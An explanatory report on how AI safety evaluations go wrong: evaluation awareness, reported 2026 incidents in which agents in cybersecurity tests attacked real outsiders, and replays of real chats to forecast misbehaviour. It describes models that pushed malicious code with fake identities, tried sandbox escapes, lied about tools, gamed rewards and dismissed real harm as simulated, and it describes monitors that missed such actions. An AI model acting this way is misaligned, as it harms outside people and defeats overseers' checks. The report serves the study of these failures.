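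Any interference with a model's internal activity might make it behave worse, so Anthropic also subtracted five irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. These did not consistently reduce mentions of tests, but some shifted the misbehaviour score by a comparable amount, which weakens the case that awareness of being tested caused the whole change. The 200 scenarios also over-represented those in which the model often mentioned tests, so the average effect across all audits may be smaller.

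The patterns may represent more than awareness of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that a pattern for awareness can overlap with the one that makes a model refuse requests. Subtracting it could then increase harmful compliance by weakening refusal, even if the model's belief about the test made no difference. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that its testing pattern may also affect how friendly and conversational the model is.

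The interventions might also not remove awareness completely, which would make its effect look too small. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examined a model trained to print a marker whenever it believed it was being tested. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while changing its internal activity worked less well. Telling the model that it was in deployment also had a much weaker effect, perhaps because companies can test deployed models too.

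Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning does not necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests either. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied coding models trained to add a certain kind of label to their code more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. It still used the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests than in real use, and for a smaller model the difference was 65.3 points. Because these models were trained to behave differently, the result doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an evaluator can't rule it out by searching transcripts for the word "test".

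An unrealistic scene can also distort a result even when the model does not recognise the test. Anthropic rewrote some of the coding tasks it used to train Mythos 5 so that they looked more like real requests. Certain presentation habits that training had rewarded became less common, although the model's awareness of being graded fell only modestly.

The experiments only partly resolve the objection. They give good reason to think that awareness of being tested affects some behaviours in some models, but the effects in Mythos 5 were modest and uncertain in size. If a model recognises a test, that doesn't by itself show an evaluator whether the model is hiding worse behaviour.

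### Tests that make a model look too safe or too dangerous

The resulting error depends on how often the model takes each setting for a test. For either setting,

failure rate = s × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (failure rate when it doesn't),

where s is the share of cases in which it suspects one.

Suppose a model sabotages 1% of the tasks it believes are real and none of those it believes are tests. If it believes 90% of simulated tasks and 10% of real ones are tests, it will sabotage 0.1% of the simulated tasks and 0.9% of the real ones, so the test understates the failure rate ninefold. If the model instead sabotages 1% of the tasks it believes are tests and none of those it believes are real, the two rates are reversed and the test overstates the failure rate ninefold.

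The evidence suggests that tests sometimes make models look safer than they are. According to Bharadwaj, researchers at UK AISI and Goodfire, an AI company, found that newer open models mention tests more often than older ones, and that this inflates their measured safety. A developer could then see scores improve from one version to the next even if behaviour in real use stayed the same.

Other work suggests the opposite. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. In a biosecurity test, a version of Mythos 5 without its usual training to refuse harmful requests justified helping partly by saying it was in an evaluation. That version was built to comply, so it might have helped anyway. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that in some cases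 of misbehaviour in tests, models are acting out what researchers seem to expect. Models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, also became better at detecting signs of a test.

The direction of the effect can depend on the purpose the model attributes to the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. A single rate of evaluation awareness combines the two, so evaluators can't use it to correct a failure rate without knowing which kind of awareness it reflects.

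But if the model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use, its suspicion causes no error in the test's prediction. In the saboteur example, a model that also suspected a test in 90% of real tasks would have the same failure rate in both. This matters for extreme scenarios because a real order to help shut down a rival model might look just as suspicious as a simulated one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the surroundings are.

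Evaluators would need real cases to know whether a model that suspects a test in a simulation would also suspect one in a real emergency. Anthropic says it can't tell for its own models because it lacks a reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes. More realistic simulations would predict a model's behaviour more accurately if real emergencies seem genuine to it. But if the model would doubt real emergencies too, a simulation it believes completely could be less accurate than one it doubts.

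A model can be dangerous when it wrongly suspects that a real situation is simulated. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that during a security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise while wrongly stating that they were simulated. An evaluator who measures suspicion only in simulations would not learn how often a model makes this mistake.

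Real use provides some reassurance about milder failures. Anthropic says its deployed models have behaved broadly as its tests led it to expect, though it does not publish comparable failure rates for testing and deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that, during use inside the company, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases the model was trying to finish a user's task, and the monitoring found no long-term deception. But monitoring can miss failures too, and a company's own staff may seldom put a model in the situations that the audits were built to represent.

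## Real incidents recreated in simulation

Evaluators usually simulate cases because they have few real ones to study. In the summer of 2026, they instead started from real incidents, in which AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and companies. Evaluators then simulated similar circumstances to find out how readily the agents would do it again and whether other models would do the same.

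The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, simulated cyberattacks in which an agent tries to break into an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. But these agents reached the open internet, where they dealt with real systems and people.

### Agents that attacked outside the exercise

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

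UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. As OpenAI notes in its account, the instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

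Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four further incidents, which the company found in its own records. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the fourth was later found, so Anthropic ran a broader search of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

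| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system, then stopped | First another competitor's practice target, later a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the invented one, and altered user data | A real website that was part of the exercise |
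| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after a fault prevented it from giving up the task | Part of the exercise |

These counts can't be turned into a general failure rate. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of UK AISI's runs, but Anthropic's first search found only six such runs in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's figure covers many models and tasks, and most of those agents probably never faced a dead end that gave them a reason to look elsewhere. The 21% is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% if the 43 runs were independent, but they were not, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

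A search of transcripts can also miss this kind of failure if it relies on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, apparently because it relied on the model's statements that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% after Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts found the Mythos 5 incident again, but it could have missed others because of a similar weakness.

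### Why audits before release gave no warning

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in alignment tests "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". When the company later recreated the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning from its audits of misbehaviour this severe.

The main problem was that Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and set a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic is extending its audits to runs thousands of turns long. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its incident and published the malicious package only after about 1,400, so a short audit could have ended long before the worst behaviour.

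Adding one such scenario to a large audit would barely have changed the overall score, so evaluators would have had to look at that scenario's results separately.

### Replaying the recorded runs

In its first account of the incidents, in July, Anthropic relied largely on the models' written reasoning and concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such a strong claim based on the model's own statements. To test the explanation, its researchers used resampling, in which they cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence in it and had the model continue many times. When a continuation ran for several turns, another Claude model made up the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

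In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the malicious package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of continuations in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But Mythos 5 still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had without those signs. An unmistakable statement that it was contacting a live host on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

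Opus 4.7 had described its target as a real website from the start. It took some action against the company in about 69% of continuations, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a stronger message from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's behavior apparently depended on its belief that it had permission. The two models had attacked outsiders for different reasons, which the researchers could not have learned just by counting attacks.

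Resampling also showed that one recorded outcome may have been lucky. The internal research model had stopped attacking when it recognised a company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the same reasoning carried over from one set of ten actions to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

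UK AISI replayed its own incident in a similar way. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers had Mythos 5 summarise its work just as it was about to submit the malicious code. They then added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran 25 simulated continuations at each of nine levels, from no added statements to 16.

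The added statements did not reduce the attacks. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs even with all 16 statements. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it about the attack directly, about four statements were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Asking a model what it thinks of an action is an easy substitute for observing what it does, but in this case the answers would have predicted the opposite of its behaviour.

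Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on what UK AISI asked the models. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

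A replay begins with the model already committed to a course of action, which may make further misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. A replay's failure rate therefore applies to an agent that has already begun to misbehave, not to one starting the task. UK AISI also edited the agent's own summary from the original incident, replacing misleading words, such as "persona" for real people, with neutral ones. Mythos 5 still attacked, so the misleading summary can't be the whole explanation.

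Replays are less suitable for comparing models, because every model except the original has to continue another model's behaviour. At the decision point in Mythos 5's transcript, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. At the decision point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5 declined about 38% of the time. An evaluator who had only one of these transcripts could have ranked either model first, depending on which transcript it was.

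### New scenarios based on the incidents

Anthropic used its internal version of Petri, the automated auditing tool, to build new exercises that test how models behave when they start a task themselves. Each exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It also tested ordinary software tasks that an agent could not finish without trying to get out of its *sandbox*, the closed system meant to contain it.

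UK AISI separately built 100 simulated exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. It measured how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severe harm (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
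| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not tested |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | Not tested |

Of the four models tested in both sets of cybersecurity exercises, Mythos 5 ranked worst and Opus 4.8 second worst in each set. The rank correlation between the sets is 0.8 because only Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 swap places, and their scores were close to each other in both sets. This is fairly good evidence about which model is most likely to behave this way in such an exercise.

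In Anthropic's results, the models' ranking in the cybersecurity exercises does not predict their ranking in the software sandbox tasks, with a rank correlation of zero across the eight models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in all its recreations, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of the cybersecurity exercises but never tried to escape in the software tasks. Anthropic is cautious about the exact order of the models because the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

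The rates agree even less. Opus 5 failed in 31% of runs in Anthropic's exercises and 1% in UK AISI's. Different definitions explain part of the gap, because Anthropic's test counted faking an identity as severe harm. In UK AISI's exercises, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably too high, because the auditor tries to draw out misbehaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real agents face impossible tasks or unclear permissions.

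For two models, UK AISI's simulation can be compared with the real exercise that inspired it. Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21% of its real runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of simulated ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3% and 7%. The simulation ranked the two models correctly, but its rate for Mythos 5 was about three times the real rate, even though it counted only one of the more serious kinds of action. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance, since it took unsanctioned action in only one real run. Other differences between the exercise and the simulation could have lowered the real rates. For example, UK AISI stopped all the real runs when it discovered the incident.

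Equal scores can also have different causes. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's simulation. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that doing so would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have tried. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because its long reasoning used up its text limit before the planned end of 153 of its 200 runs.

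UK AISI used these exercises to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra overstepped more often than earlier OpenAI models. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own alignment tests, however, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, because a model can be safer across a wide range of situations but more dangerous in one of them.

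### Models that correctly call the scenario fake

GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic had the same problem, since in every run where a Claude model did severe harm, its reasoning described something in the scenario as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of its severe-harm runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people or organisations it met as bots or actors.

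This makes it hard to tell whether a model would do the same harm in a real exercise, because a simulation can't show how often the model would also call a real exercise fake.

The real incidents provide some of the missing evidence for Mythos 5. In its reasoning, the model treated tool results as part of a simulation at 72% of its steps, even though it was connected to the real internet. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss its harmful behaviour in simulations just because it had called them fake. UK AISI recommends that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. It also notes that OpenAI found models describing their environment as simulated in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic.

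There is no comparable real incident for the newer Claude models. They were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that UK AISI's exercises were tests of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. UK AISI therefore can't say whether the newer models did better because they had become safer or because they had become better at spotting such tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine real runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. It found severe overreach and dishonesty, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether the newer models improved because of better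 training or awareness of being tested.

Anthropic and UK AISI were each investigating a failure in their own testing, and they shared findings with each other. Both therefore arranged for an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement allows METR to interview staff and read transcripts outside the period of the incidents. UK AISI was giving METR access to its transcripts in October.

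### A recreated attack that no released model carried out

In another incident that summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic built a simplified version in which an agent could reach the flag only by attacking a simulated Hugging Face. It made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight released Claude models carried out the attack.

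Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score without doing the task properly. This model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The zeros are more informative because this result shows that the scenario can reveal the failure in a model inclined to it. Kaur's advice to try an attack method on a model known to be unsafe serves the same purpose.

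Observing no failures in the released models doesn't rule out a fairly common failure. The error range for the 38% is about 26% to 52%, which is what 50 runs would give. If each released model also had 50 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate in this scenario would be 6% by the rule of three.

Anthropic also did not test the OpenAI models involved in the real attack. If those models had attacked the simulated company too, the scenario would probably have kept the features that mattered. Without that check, the simplification might have removed whatever prompted the real attack, in which case the zeros for Claude would mean little. Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises are better supported in this respect, because Mythos 5 misbehaved both in the real incidents and in the recreation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes a test related to the Hugging Face incident,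 similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### How training may lead a model to expect a simulation

Companies train agents largely in simulated software, where a purchase or a deleted file affects no one. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. Suppose a model has learned to expect 1,000 simulated environments for every real one, and it sees a security certificate that is 100 times more likely to appear on a real system than on a simulated one. The odds of a simulation are still ten to one, so even on a real system the model would be 91% confident that it was in a simulation.

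Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. Many of these cases were computer tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was in fact in a sandbox, but the same reasoning would be dangerous if a model mistook a real system for a simulated one.

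The training records do not show that this habit caused the incidents. In the tasks where it was most common, its rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, so training did not appear to reward it. Opus 5 had a higher late-training rate, 0.21%, but did less harm than Mythos 5 in the recreated exercises.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its incident, without the history of the task. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly treated the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. A general expectation of simulations also can't explain this difference, because it should have led the copies to make the same mistake.

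UK AISI identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which favoured continuing the attack. In some answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although it had been in use since June 2026. UK AISI suspects that training favoured reasoning that lets a model complete its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning, but says its evidence for this is indirect.

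Anthropic had prepared training tasks that might have helped, in which a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. The company left them out of the released version of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, but now considers this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

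That comparison also used simulated scenarios, so it does not show that the retrained model would stop at a real boundary. But such training is meant to make a model respect its limits even when it thinks nothing around it is real. If the training succeeded, the model's behaviour in a simulation could predict its behaviour on real systems, even when it recognised the simulation.

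## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Recreated incidents start from failures that evaluators already know about. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method called *deployment simulation*, which starts from ordinary use instead. They take conversations that people had with an existing model, remove its last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. The test is partly synthetic. The user's messages are real, but the new reply goes to a grader rather than a user. If the model calls a tool, a simulator may have to invent the result.

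Random sampling keeps the natural mix of situations, so the share of bad replies directly estimates the failure rate in deployment. Evaluators don't need a separate figure for how often each situation occurs. The drawback is that rare situations are as rare in the sample as in deployment.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. The method has five steps:

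1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, using software as close as possible to what it will have after release.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, count the bad replies and record the rate as the forecast for X.
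5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the rates.

For example, a user might have asked the original model about a tax form and, three messages later, asked it to check a total. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the original model's earlier answers, and responds only to the last message. The replay therefore can't show how the user would have reacted to the new model's response, or how the conversation might have gone wrong later. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

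Anthropic's tests with continued conversations about suicide and self-harm are similar, but OpenAI samples its conversations at random to estimate how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the forecast and measured rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 5 harmless replies in every 100,000, those false alarms appear in both rates. The rates could therefore agree closely even if most of the flags were wrong. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect.

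### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding sessions and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

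Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate, help with self-harm or encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background. Williams and colleagues adapted these nine from the "production evaluations" that OpenAI described in December 2025, an earlier effort to use real traffic to anticipate misbehaviour.

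The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that each new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model had. The other used OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, which are real prompts on which earlier models had failed. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI describes these tests as deliberately difficult. To turn a test score into a forecast, the team fitted a line for each category:

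log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is its failure rate in real use. Each line had only three earlier models to fit, so its slope and height were uncertain. Difficult prompts were available for only nine of the 20 categories, all of them about harmful content.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. For the earlier models, the outcomes were already available when the team made its forecasts.

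### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

The best results concern the direction of large changes. Nine categories and three model changes gave the team 27 comparisons between the replays and the difficult prompts.

| Size of the change in real use | Comparisons | Replays right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
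| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Difficult prompts can wrongly suggest that a new model is worse, as they did for requests for help with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on these prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use it fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The replays correctly predicted a fall, from 26.1 to 14.3 per 100,000. The difficult prompts contain only cases that earlier models had failed on, and a new model can do worse on those while doing better on ordinary requests.

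Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed were about extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict a rise or a fall. Without these three cases, the replays have a much smaller lead, scoring nine out of ten against seven out of ten for the difficult prompts.

The replays predicted the direction of small changes little better than chance. Those errors matter less to a developer, and some of the small changes may be noise. For GPT-5.4, the only model with blind forecasts, the replays and the difficult prompts each got seven of nine directions right, but the replays got all four large changes right and the difficult prompts got only two.

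### Forecasting the rate itself

Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three new models, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The rates run from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so any forecast that separates common failures from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

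The registered test found no advantage either. It scored each forecast p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of bad replies among N real ones. A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The replays had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average was slightly worse than that of the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). A few categories account for most of the result.

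| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the replays predicted it to within 5%. They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often as GPT-5.2, but it fabricated them more often.

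In eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replays' estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. The same was true in only three of the other nine categories. This is partly inevitable, because assuming no change is already fairly accurate when the rate changes little. But a developer can't know before release which categories will change a lot, and so can't choose the better method for each.

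The registered test also provides little information about rare failures, because common ones dominate the score. The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts counts about 40 times as much as the 3.5-fold error on extremism, though an evaluator worried about a rare harm may care more about the extremism error. The extremism forecast was too low, as were 11 of the other 19 forecasts.

The replays scored better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues state that this comparison should not count as confirmatory because the team corrected errors after seeing the data. With the forecasts as registered in April, the replays had scored better in eight categories (p = 0.006). The team then found a mistake in its calculation of the difficult-prompt forecasts, and correcting it made them more accurate. It also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts,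 which it had entered as 74 instead of 267.7. That error had made the replays look better against the previous model's rates.

Part of the replays' remaining advantage comes from the difficulty of forecasting from a test that produces no failures. On the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0%, from which the fitted line forecast a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the replays predicted 12.0.

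### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. For example, a model asked for the total cost of a trip might enter the sum into the tool and present this as research. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe calculator hacking as a habit that GPT-5.1 had learned.

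Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the four releases. The team's automated audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. A replay can therefore reveal a failure absent from the original conversations, because the failure comes from the new model. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was also the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch something subtle or rare.

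For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. The forecast implied that the habit would become about six times rarer than in GPT-5.2, when in fact it became three times more common. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the source of such errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This splits the error into two factors:

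forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate).

The three rates on conversations with a named model all come from replays by GPT-5.4, and the real rate comes from GPT-5.4's actual use. The first factor measures the effect of using older conversations. The second measures the effect of the replay environment (the software and tools around the model), because the model and the conversations are the same on both sides of that comparison.

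The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment accounts for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replays ran through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since changed this. They regard the finding as good news because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how users will change. To find out whether the fix worked, they would need to check another set of forecasts against another release.

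Changes in the conversations can still matter. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions while it is in use, which may explain part of this variation. The team sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

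### Conversations that do not look like tests

Replays have a clearer advantage over invented scenes in evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses in real conversations, replays and a range of standard tests. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test, and had other graders look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning.

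| Transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of alignment | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

A model can be expected to recognise a mathematics competition as a test. The copies often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". They mistook real conversations for tests mostly because users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. The more useful finding is how close the replays came to real use, since suspecting a test equally often in both settings would cause no error in a forecast.

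However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. When replay is used to forecast a new model's behavior, the earlier replies come from an older model. The comparison therefore does not test whether a new model would notice the difference in style and become suspicious.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a later study from OpenAI, suggests that a model's behaviour in a test depends more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen examined agents that met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models were less likely to behave well in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

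Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. Tests of this kind can therefore overstate the failure rate. An ordinary conversation gives a model less reason to guess what an evaluator wants, which may be part of why replays predict behaviour better.

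### Coding agents and their tools

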